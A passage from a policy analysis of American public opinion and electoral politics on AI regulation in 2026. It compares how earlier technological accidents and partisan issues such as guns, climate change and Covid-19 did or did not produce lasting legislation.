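Mentioning China does not always turn Republicans against regulation, though. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats. Almost a quarter of all voters were unsure. Either the wording made the difference, or Republicans changed their minds between March and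 September, by which time their president had dismissed the fear of extinction as a hoax. No published series repeats the same trade-off question often enough to show which explanation is right.

The parties' supporters also disagreed about working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with others, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A treaty would therefore initially divide the parties' supporters more than a domestic testing law would, although some of the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups liked the idea of a treaty.

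### Which party do voters trust with AI?

Two polls that appeared a week apart in September 2026 differed on which party has the advantage on AI. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, published by Axios on September 15, Rothschild (2026) reported that Republicans led 42 to 40 percent on AI in a *New York Times*/Siena poll. AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led. On September 22, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described the Democratic advantage as "significant" in its summary, without giving a figure.

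The Republican lead in the first poll was well within the margin of error, so the polls conflict less than the headlines suggest. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The *Times* published its results the morning after Trump's "hoax" post, so its interviewers had almost certainly finished before most voters heard about it, whereas Rasmussen began interviewing two days after the post. Rasmussen also found Democrats ahead on national security around the same time, which suggests that its respondents preferred Democrats on most issues. That alone may not explain the Democratic lead on AI, because *Times* respondents preferred Democrats on the economy and immigration but not on AI.

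The answer options probably matter more. When pollsters let people reject both parties or say they are unsure, each party's share is much lower.

| Poll | What it asked | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | Which party does a better job handling AI | 18% | 20% | 30% said about the same, 33% not sure |
| Navigator, December 2025 | Which party they trust to handle AI | 23% | 25% | Most trusted neither or did not know |
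| *New York Times*/Siena, September 2026 | Which party they trust more to handle AI | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Which party they trust to do a better job handling AI | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |

In the *Times* poll, 82 percent of voters picked a party, roughly twice the share in YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* or the AP-NORC poll. The *Times* probably gave them little encouragement to answer "neither". A forced choice can be useful, since voters face one on election day, but it makes weak leanings look like firm trust. AP-NORC interviewed people after both September polls and found the parties two points apart. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own side was better equipped to deal with AI, and about three in ten said neither was.

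Pew Research Center similarly found in July that 51 percent of people agreed with neither party's policies on AI. Apart from Rasmussen's, these polls suggest that neither party clearly owns the issue, which fits Annenberg's 2024 finding that voters saw little difference between Harris and Trump on AI.

"Handling AI" is also a vague phrase. Someone who wants more data centres can trust Republicans on AI because the party will build them, and someone who wants none can trust Republicans because the local Republican mayor opposes them. Rothschild found that Democrats had no common position and some Republicans were more cautious than their president, so voters had good reason to be confused. Answers to the *Times* poll also varied strongly by age, which the total does not show. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

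### How much do voters care?

Opinions on regulating AI have changed less than the importance people attach to AI. In Navigator's surveys, support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, while the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7 to 21 percent. In Rasmussen's surveys, support for more regulation rose by three points between March and September, which is within the margin of error.

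Most of that increase came late, with the figure rising from 11 percent in August, after the Hugging Face breach, to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Congress also paid more attention in September than in July. We cannot use the monthly figures to separate the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation from that of the president's response to it or the election campaign.

AI still ranked far behind ordinary economic worries. In October, 61 percent of Americans named inflation and the cost of living as a top-five issue. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), where voters had to choose a single biggest issue, 2 percent chose AI and 29 percent chose the cost of living. But some people who worry about AI may have counted it under jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than saw foreign competition or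 illegal immigration as one.

### Data centres and the midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger about the data centres that AI companies need. People who live near them worry about electricity bills, noise and water, whatever they think about rogue agents. The issue was particularly difficult for Republicans because Trump supported building data centres, while 43 percent of Republican voters wanted to limit them.

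The clearest evidence of the anger comes from ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a proposal. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. A ballot measure has no party label and covers one issue. But a place usually holds such a vote only when many residents already object, so the 41 places are not typical of the country.

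Both sides of the argument about AI regulation also spent heavily on candidates through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, which suggests that the donors saw a chance of winning support on AI in both parties.

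A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest fight was within the Democratic Party, in the June primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on the safety of advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

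Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

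The results do not strongly support the claim by Public First, an interested party, that they were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Fortune*'s count of the closest races, which Stan cites, found that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for their links to the AI industry, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than those the industry backed. It seems more likely that Republicans in close races lost because it was a bad year for their party. A network that spends mostly on safe seats will also have many winners whatever voters think of AI, so neither side can learn much from its own success rate.

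The polls before the election point to other explanations for the Democratic victory. Hurley and Schmidt (2026), in *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink*, attributed the Democratic lead in the *Times* poll largely to frustration with Trump's handling of the economy. In mid-October, PBS News' *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026) reported that a strong majority thought the president was falling short at home and abroad. AI was also the only issue on which the *Times* poll had Republicans ahead, which would be odd if it had been a main reason for the Democratic victory.

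A better test would compare similar places. Suppose Democrats gained six points on average across a state, and eight points in counties where a company had proposed a data centre. If the counties were otherwise alike, the proposal could explain about two points of the gain. They might not be alike, because companies choose sites with cheap land and good power lines, and such places may have been changing politically for other reasons. Two points can decide a close Senate race, so Andrews may well owe the seat to that nickname, but we can't tell from the result alone.

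## When did accidents with earlier technologies produce lasting law?

AI incidents are too recent for anyone to say which laws will outlast them, so four shocks from older technologies make a useful comparison: the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the birth defects that the drug thalidomide caused around 1960, and the European alarm over genetically modified food that followed "mad cow" disease in 1996. For each, we can ask whether people could see the harm, whether somebody had already drafted a law, how the parties and interest groups lined up beforehand, and whether a law followed within two years and is still in force.

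### A tanker and a fourteen-year-old bill

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The bill that became the Oil Pollution Act had been introduced in the House eight days earlier, according to NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and weather. Its sponsor, the North Carolina Democrat Walter Jones, recounted in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989) that his committee had approved a version in every Congress since 1975. The full House had passed a version in five of those Congresses, once by 288 votes to 11.

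Each version made whoever spilled oil pay for the damage, usually up to a limit, and created a fund, financed by the oil industry, to cover the rest. Few people opposed that idea, but the House and Senate disagreed about preemption. Most House versions would have displaced some state liability laws or cleanup funds so that companies faced one national system, while the Senate's 1986 bill left state law alone. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the eventual law, says preemption was an "insurmountable obstacle" before the spill.

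Earlier big spills had not settled this dispute. The *Argo Merchant* leaked 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in the winter of 1976–77, the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million off Brittany in 1978, and a blown-out Mexican well, Ixtoc I, released at least 125 million starting in June 1979. Each time, a comprehensive bill was before Congress or about to return, but none became law. In 1980 House members attached the oil provisions to a hazardous waste bill, which had gained momentum from the buried chemicals at Love Canal, New York. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions, but the waste law kept the oil fund's nickname, Superfund.

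The *Exxon Valdez* spill was much smaller than the French and Mexican disasters, but it happened in a place most Americans thought of as untouched. Birkland argues that pictures of oiled birds and sea mammals there angered people in a way that the same oil in an industrial harbour would not have. He also wonders whether the spill would have mattered as much twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not send live pictures from Alaska. Jones's history gives some reason to think it would have. Americans saw the 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, on television, and Congress made spillers liable for cleanup costs the following year, although the blowout released about a sixteenth as much oil. Visible damage on an American shore seems to have mattered more than either size or live coverage.

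The pictures also affected who wanted to testify. Birkland found that environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often after the spill and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and those who did talked about oil spills in general.

Even so, the law took almost 17 months. In June 1989 Jones's committee still voted 26–16 to preempt state liability laws. According to *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010), preemption was one of the last questions Congress resolved, and the final text left state law in place. Jones therefore got his bill without preemption, which he had defended for most of fourteen years. It would have been awkward for Congress to limit what Alaska could claim while Alaskans were still cleaning their beaches.

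Party conflict was mild. The House passed its version 375–5, and both chambers approved the final text unanimously. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, wanted an environmental record to run on, and the industry's trade group eventually supported the law. But Jerry Taylor of the libertarian Cato Institute told Mulkern that Bush had threatened a veto unless the law limited liability, which it did.

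The Oil Pollution Act, which Bush signed on August 18, 1990, gave the federal government power to start a cleanup without waiting for the spiller. It required tankers and many oil facilities to plan for their worst possible spill. New tankers needed double hulls, and most single-hulled ones had to leave American waters by 2010. Spillers also became liable for a wider range of losses, such as the lost income of commercial fishers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* describes these provisions and notes that the act's liability limits do not protect a company guilty of gross negligence.

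Most of this is still in force, but the parts that needed periodic action have been neglected or allowed to lapse. The Act required the president to adjust the liability limits for inflation at least every three years, and no administration did so before Congress intervened in 2006. The tax that feeds the cleanup fund expired in 1994, returned in 2006, expired again in 2018 and returned in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The IRS (2026) confirmed that it expired again on December 31, 2025. The lapse does little immediate harm because the fund held $9.6 billion in 2024, but the missing money would matter after a catastrophic spill by a company that could not pay.

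A bigger spill did not lead to another such law. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP and its partners paid about $67 billion, far more than the Act's $75 million limit on damages from an offshore rig. A bill to remove that limit failed in the Senate.

### Harm that nobody could photograph

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a pump failure shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the control room's instruments indicated that it had closed, so operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency supply because one gauge suggested there was too much water, and part of the core melted.

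The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. The accident was terrifying at the time, and more than 100,000 people left the area, but afterwards television had no pictures of damage like the oiled birds of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The nuclear industry took advantage of this. Oil companies had avoided talking about the *Exxon Valdez*, whereas Birkland found nuclear companies eager to discuss Three Mile Island before Congress as proof that their backup safety systems worked.

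Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had made up their minds years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, ran nuclear policy with a single joint committee of Congress. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland quotes, found that this arrangement had collapsed by 1974 and that civilian nuclear power was already "for all practical purposes, dead". Their finding also casts doubt on the popular belief that the accident killed the American nuclear industry.

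Opponents wanted a six-month halt to permits for new reactors. In May 1979 the House Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, said he would be "very surprised" if it did not pass (newspaper report, *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*). The Senate rejected a halt on July 17, with 57 votes against (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Power*, 1979). President Jimmy Carter's administration had opposed it. The House then rejected one by 254 to 135 (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Construction Moratorium*, 1979). Republicans held fewer than 160 House seats, so more than 90 Democrats must have voted no. Nuclear power divided environmentalists from the industry, and Democrats from one another, more than it divided the two parties.

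Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report harshly criticized the company and the regulator but did not recommend a halt. Kemeny explained in *Supplemental Views* that eight of the inquiry's commissioners had voted for at least one version of a halt but could not agree on the criteria. The Kemeny Commission's *Commission Recommendations* also proposed replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator. Carter preferred to strengthen the agency's management, and said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (1980) that he wanted to preserve "the advantages of the Commission form".

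The accident, then, led to little statutory change beyond that reorganisation and a 1980 requirement on emergency planning. Yet in *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The NRC could make major changes without new legislation because it already had the power to order them at every licensed plant. It revised operator training, required better control-room instruments and regular emergency drills, and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. This list comes from the NRC, which has an interest in showing that it learned from the accident, but the changes are specific enough to check.

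In 1979 the industry also created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and reports the results privately to the company's executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that companies accepted this because another accident anywhere would endanger them all. He also stressed that the institute could rely on the NRC's power to punish a plant that ignored it. The institute would have had much less influence without that backing.

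These arrangements have lasted more than four decades under presidents of both parties. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, which may change them.

### A drug that America had not approved

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings in 1959 on why medicines cost so much. His 1961 bill would have required drug companies to license their patents to competitors after three years and to prove that their drugs worked. The companies fought it. In June 1962, administration officials and senators from both parties met without Kefauver and weakened what was left of the bill.

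Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in West Germany and Britain. It was never sold in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had repeatedly refused an American company's application as incomplete because she wanted better evidence that the drug was safe. The company had still given more than two million tablets to doctors for trials, and at least 17 American babies were affected.

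The manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in West Germany in November 1961, but most Americans learned of their narrow escape on July 15, 1962, when the *Washington Post* ran a story about Kelsey after a tip from Kefauver's staff. Magazines soon ran many photographs of affected European babies. Sherri Finkbine, an Arizona television presenter, had taken tablets her husband brought from Britain, and her search for an abortion gave the disaster an American victim. The Senate passed a revived bill 78–0 in August, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10, 87 days after the *Post*'s story.

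The law had little to do with prices or the failure that thalidomide had exposed in Europe. Kelsey had kept the drug out of the United States under a 1938 safety rule. Congress now required companies to prove that drugs were effective, get the FDA's explicit approval before selling them, and obtain consent from patients in trials. The consent requirement did address the thalidomide tablets that doctors had handed out. Congress dropped the patent provisions. As with the aviation laws after September 11, the event helped pass existing proposals, but only those that the strongest opponents could tolerate.

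The requirement to prove effectiveness is still the basis of American drug approval. When the FDA applied it to medicines already on the market, the agency found more than 1,000 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Partly in response to such criticism, later laws have sped up the approval of drugs for serious diseases, but Congress has kept the requirement.

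### From beef to soybeans

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow" disease, appeared in British cattle in 1986. For ten years ministers assured the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister fed his young daughter a burger on camera. On March 20, 1996, the government admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, which eventually killed about 180 Britons.

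Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of an American soybean genetically modified to survive weedkiller. The modified beans arrived that autumn mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Nobody has shown that any approved modified crop made people ill, but opponents did not need such evidence, because they could ask why anyone should believe the officials who had said beef was safe.

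A law on new kinds of food followed in January 1997, though the Commission had proposed it in 1992. The dispute continued. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block further approvals, and the EU approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Tougher laws in 2001 and 2003 required a risk assessment for each product, tracking through the supply chain, and a label on food in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient was modified.

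In the United States, the Reagan administration decided in 1986 that existing agencies would judge the product, not the method used to make it. The FDA said in 1992 that most genetically modified foods needed no special approval, and the Clinton administration kept the policy. In 2000, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled the shells, but Congress passed no new law. When Congress required labels in 2016, it also preempted a stricter law in Vermont.

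In a 1999 comparison of surveys, George Gaskell and colleagues suggested that Americans' greater trust in their regulators helped explain why they accepted modified food more readily than Europeans did. BSE would account for some of that difference, but probably not all. Europe had adopted a special law on releasing modified organisms in 1990, six years before the beef crisis broke. Austria was among the strongest opponents of modified food, and 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against it in 1997, four years before the country found its first cow with BSE. The British government generally favoured the technology, even though Britain had the worst BSE outbreak. The scandal seems to have strengthened an existing suspicion and spread it to people who had not thought about genetics before.

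The European rules have lasted more than twenty years, despite a successful complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina at the World Trade Organization. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban growing modified crops on their own territory. In December 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to loosen the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

### What the lasting laws had in common

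| | *Exxon Valdez* | Three Mile Island | Thalidomide | Modified food after BSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Oiled wildlife and beaches | None outside the plant | Photographs of babies, mostly abroad | Dead cattle and BSE victims, but none from modified food |
| Proposal already drafted | Yes, since 1975 | A halt to permits, without agreed terms | Yes, but mainly about prices | Yes, since 1992 |
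| Line-up beforehand | Both parties in favour, House and Senate split over state law | Industry against environmentalists, Democrats divided | Drug companies and senators of both parties against Kefauver | Governments divided, mostly not by party |
| Law within two years | Yes, in 17 months | Minor provisions | Yes, in 11 months | Yes, with stricter laws after five to seven years |
| Survival | Core intact, the tax has lapsed | Agency rules and industry body survive | Core intact | Core intact, with some loosening |

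For both American statutes, a bill had been drafted and people could see the harm in pictures. Opponents had worked through committees and negotiations rather than publicly as a party, so they could retreat without contradicting themselves. Both sponsors had to make concessions, with Jones giving up preemption and Kefauver giving up the price controls that were the purpose of his original bill.

Permanent agencies also helped the rules to last. The Coast Guard checks ships, the NRC inspects reactors, the FDA reviews drugs, and the EU created a food safety authority in 2002, largely because of BSE. Birkland's wider comparison in *After Disaster* suggests that organised groups matter too. A community of scientists and engineers lobbied Congress for earthquake research and safer building. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the response to them was mostly relief money, a difference that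 deaths and damage alone would not predict.

AI incidents have rarely met all these conditions together. Sexual deepfakes came closest, because people could recognise the victims, and the Take It Down Act followed. After the Hugging Face breach, legislators had bills ready, including the AI Kill Switch Act, but the public could see no damage, which makes the breach look more like Three Mile Island than the *Exxon Valdez*. Congress has also not settled the preemption dispute over AI, and it took fourteen years and the *Exxon Valdez* spill to settle the one over oil. AI has no specialist regulator that can order changes without waiting for Congress, as the NRC could in 1979. The audits that AI companies promised the White House resemble the nuclear industry's own inspections, but no regulator can shut down an AI company that fails them.

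### The accidents that left nothing behind

All four cases are famous partly because of what followed them. Grumbles and Manley (1995), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, describe a familiar pattern of environmental crisis and legislative response. They cite Love Canal and Superfund; the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, and an American law on the public's right to know about chemicals; and the *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act. Every accident on their list is paired with a statute, so the list can't show how often accidents lead to statutes.

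Suppose a researcher found 100 serious accidents, and somebody had already drafted a suitable bill before 40 of them. Ten of those 40 led to a law, as did five of the other 60. A researcher who studied only the 15 laws would find a drafted bill behind two-thirds of them and might conclude that a good draft nearly guarantees success. In fact a draft tripled the chance of a law, but only from about 8 percent to 25 percent. Jones's bill similarly failed to advance after the *Argo Merchant*, *Amoco Cadiz* and Ixtoc I accidents.

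Accidents that produced no lasting law are hard to find because people forget them. In 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown. The accident released no significant radiation and led to no major law, and few Americans have heard of it. Comparing it with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island might explain why that similar failure became a national emergency. The reason may be that the Three Mile Island operators lost control for days in front of reporters, or that the country had become more suspicious of nuclear power in the meantime.

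In *After Disaster*, Birkland avoids part of the problem by including disasters that produced no reaction. He compared disasters within each field by deaths, property damage and the number of people who might be affected, and measured how much the congressional agenda grew after each one. This measures only attention, so learning which laws last would require following the same disasters for decades and checking which rules agencies still enforce.

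## What do events change once an issue is partisan?

When the *Exxon Valdez* hit the reef, most politicians in both parties already wanted an oil spill law. On guns, most Democratic politicians have for decades wanted stricter laws and most Republicans looser ones, so mass shootings show what a shocking event can do once an issue is partisan. There have also been enough mass shootings, under both Democratic and Republican legislatures, for researchers to compare the results statistically.

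### What legislatures do after a mass shooting

In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They counted 169 mass shootings, each a single incident unrelated to gangs or other crime in which an attacker killed at least four people, at least three of them from outside the attacker's family.

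The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that had a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose legislators in one state file 16 firearm bills in the year before a shooting and 20 in the year after it, while the count in states without a shooting rises from 16 to 17. The method attributes three of the four extra bills to the shooting. It assumes that bill counts would otherwise have changed by the same amount in all the states, so the researchers allowed for each state's own long-term trend. They also repeated the analysis with invented shootings placed at random and found no effect.

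A shooting led to about 15 percent more firearm bills in the following year, or 2.4 more in an average state. The effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, possibly by chance |
| Firearm laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, possibly by chance |
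| Laws that loosen restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, possibly by chance |
| Laws that tighten restrictions | No clear change | No clear change |

The likely explanation is that a shooting makes legislators pay attention to guns, and the majority party then decides which bills pass. An extra hour of gun coverage on the national evening news after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills, but deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the death toll. Republicans who believe that armed citizens stop attackers can treat a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns. In 2019, the year after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed teachers to carry guns in school.

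The apparent lack of effect on tighter laws is uncertain because the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real effect. To classify each law as tighter or looser, the researchers paid two people to read a short summary without knowing the state or the party in power. This part of the analysis included only the 37 percent of laws that both readers called tighter or both called looser. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to tighter laws under both parties, but that result rests on only 11 cases. Florida's response to the Parkland shooting is consistent with it. Three weeks after the shooting, a Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and Rick Scott, then the governor, signed the law.

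The data also stop in 2014. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Poliquin, one of the three researchers, wrote that the gun control movement had become richer and better organised since the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut. Poliquin also wrote that several states had tightened their laws after Parkland. A study of the years since 2014 might find that Democratic legislatures respond too.

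### Why the votes stay the same

Legislators seem not to change their minds, which makes an increase in bills matter more. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2026) scored 14,585 state legislators on their votes on firearm bills from 2011 to 2022. They compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district, 53 shootings in all, with legislators who never had one.

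The average change in legislators' voting after a shooting in their district was close to zero, and the study was precise enough to rule out an average shift larger than about a fifth of the usual spread between legislators. The result was the same for school shootings, for the deadliest attacks, and for legislators of both parties. People who later won the same seats also voted no differently. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the Sandy Hook area, moved sharply towards gun control after the massacre there, but changes that large were just as common among legislators whose districts had no shooting.

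Together, these two studies suggest that a shooting changes which bills reach a vote more than how legislators vote on them. This is an inference that neither study tested. They cover different years, and Chen and Kappelman looked only at legislators in or near the affected districts. It would explain how a legislature whose members haven't changed their positions can still pass twice as many laws of the kind its majority already favored.

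A Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control after a shooting in the district would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm the story, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about firearm policy for 181 days.

Events also bring in money from outside. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026) examines donations to US House campaigns by political action committees, which collect money for candidates. After a fatal school shooting, pro-gun committees gave 31 percent more to candidates in the affected district, and gun-safety committees gave 20 percent more. If the shooting happened within two months of an election, the increases were 2,820 and 917 percent respectively, so the usual sums must have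 been small. The extra money went mainly to close races, where the two sides' spending cancelled out and had no measurable effect on the result. Gun-safety groups had been slower to respond until Parkland, according to Stanford University's *Study examines PAC contributions after school shootings* (2026). Roemer examined 225,000 donations by individuals to the National Rifle Association's political committee and found that both the number of donors and the amounts rose after school shootings.

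Researchers disagree about whether mass shootings cost Republicans votes. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that the party's vote share fell by 1.7 percentage points in counties where a mass shooting happened, and that voters and politicians moved further apart on guns. Hassell and Holbein (2024), in *Navigating Potential Pitfalls in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, reply that these counties were already becoming more Democratic before the shootings, which violates the assumption that they would otherwise have followed the same trend as other counties. After correcting for this, they found little evidence of a large effect. Their objection is convincing because the trend is visible in earlier elections, so Republican legislators have had little to fear from voters after a shooting.

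Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, a month after the Uvalde shooting, which came ten days after a racist attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act toughened background checks for buyers under 21 and extended a ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence, according to Bay News 9 (2022). It was the first major federal gun reform in nearly 30 years. The Senate approved it 65–33 with 15 Republican votes, and the House 234–193 (Courthouse News' *House sends gun control bill to Biden's desk*). Under a third of Republican senators supported it, and Fortune (2022) judged further action unlikely. The sponsors had left out an assault weapons ban and universal background checks, the measures that divided the parties most. Chris Murphy, who led the negotiations for the Democrats, later wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act with Josh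 Hawley.

If AI became as partisan as guns, a failure like Port Ellery's would lead Democratic states to require testing of dispatch software, and might lead Republican states to turn their ambulances over to private companies. Both groups of states could say they had acted on the deaths. State AI policy has not reached that point, since the study by Parinandi and colleagues found that one-party control did not explain which states adopted AI laws.

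### Climate change

Global warming was not yet a party issue in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that it had begun. George H. W. Bush, that year's Republican presidential candidate, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones.

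Voters were also close together in the late 1990s, when just under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, against about four in ten Republicans. The gap opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced. Republican belief fell further in the next few years, around the time a Democratic House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions.

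This order of events fits the argument of *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic politicians. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 into a measure of climate scepticism, and used software to track what politicians of each party said about climate in the news. Scepticism rose after Democrats spoke up more often for climate science. According to Big Think's summary of the results, changes in public opinion did not predict how many such messages would follow, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply responding to voters. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans in which they attributed statements about climate science to politicians of one party or the other, and the results also pointed to a backlash.

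Many researchers and activists instead blame a long campaign by fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks to cast doubt on the science. Merkley and Stecula see little evidence that this campaign reached the public directly, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. But it could have reached voters indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians and commentators who then passed the doubts on. A count of politicians' statements would not show where those doubts came from. Timing can't distinguish the two explanations either, because a big climate bill prompts speeches from Democrats and lobbying from oil companies in the same months.

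There is better evidence that leaders in general mattered. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. How much news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should have made equally little difference to both.

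Once the parties had separated over climate change, disasters did little to bring them back together. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded New York and New Jersey. Congress approved about $50 billion in relief but passed no law on emissions.

As with climate change, most people cannot check experts' claims about AI for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) says voters rely most on signals from their party in this situation, although those signals are often unreliable. President Trump has also called both dangers a hoax. The two issues differ mainly in who raised the alarm. The best-known advocate on climate change was Al Gore, a Democratic vice president and presidential candidate. The best-known warnings about AI have come from researchers and company executives, and Hawley, a Republican, has been among the most outspoken senators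 on the subject. Republican voters have therefore heard worries about AI from their own side, and the parties' supporters were about equally concerned in 2025. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. If their leaders become the main voices for AI rules, Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that Republican support could drop even if the rules stay the same.

### Covid-19

Opinion on Covid-19 divided by party within a few weeks, whereas opinion on climate change took more than a decade. The United States reported its first Covid-19 case on January 20, 2020. On February 28, Trump told a rally that Democrats were politicising the virus and called it "their new hoax". He later said he meant their criticism of his response. In mid-March, when the country had only a few thousand confirmed cases, Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans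 saw the outbreak as a major threat to the nation's health.

Part of that gap may have come from geography, because the virus hit Democratic cities such as Seattle and New York first. But Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between March 20 and 23 and found that party predicted people's behaviour and attitudes more consistently than anything else they measured. *Elusive Consensus*, by Jon Green and colleagues, also found a party divide in Congress. In tweets from January to March 2020, Democratic members emphasised the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and business.

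Although voters were split by party, Congress passed laws almost unanimously to spend money that voters on both sides needed. The Senate approved the CARES Act, worth about $2 trillion, by 96 votes to 0 on March 25, within days of the survey by Gadarian and colleagues.

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, examined the content of the eleven Covid-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and August 2020. All of them paid for relief, testing or treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. The first took two days from introduction to enactment.

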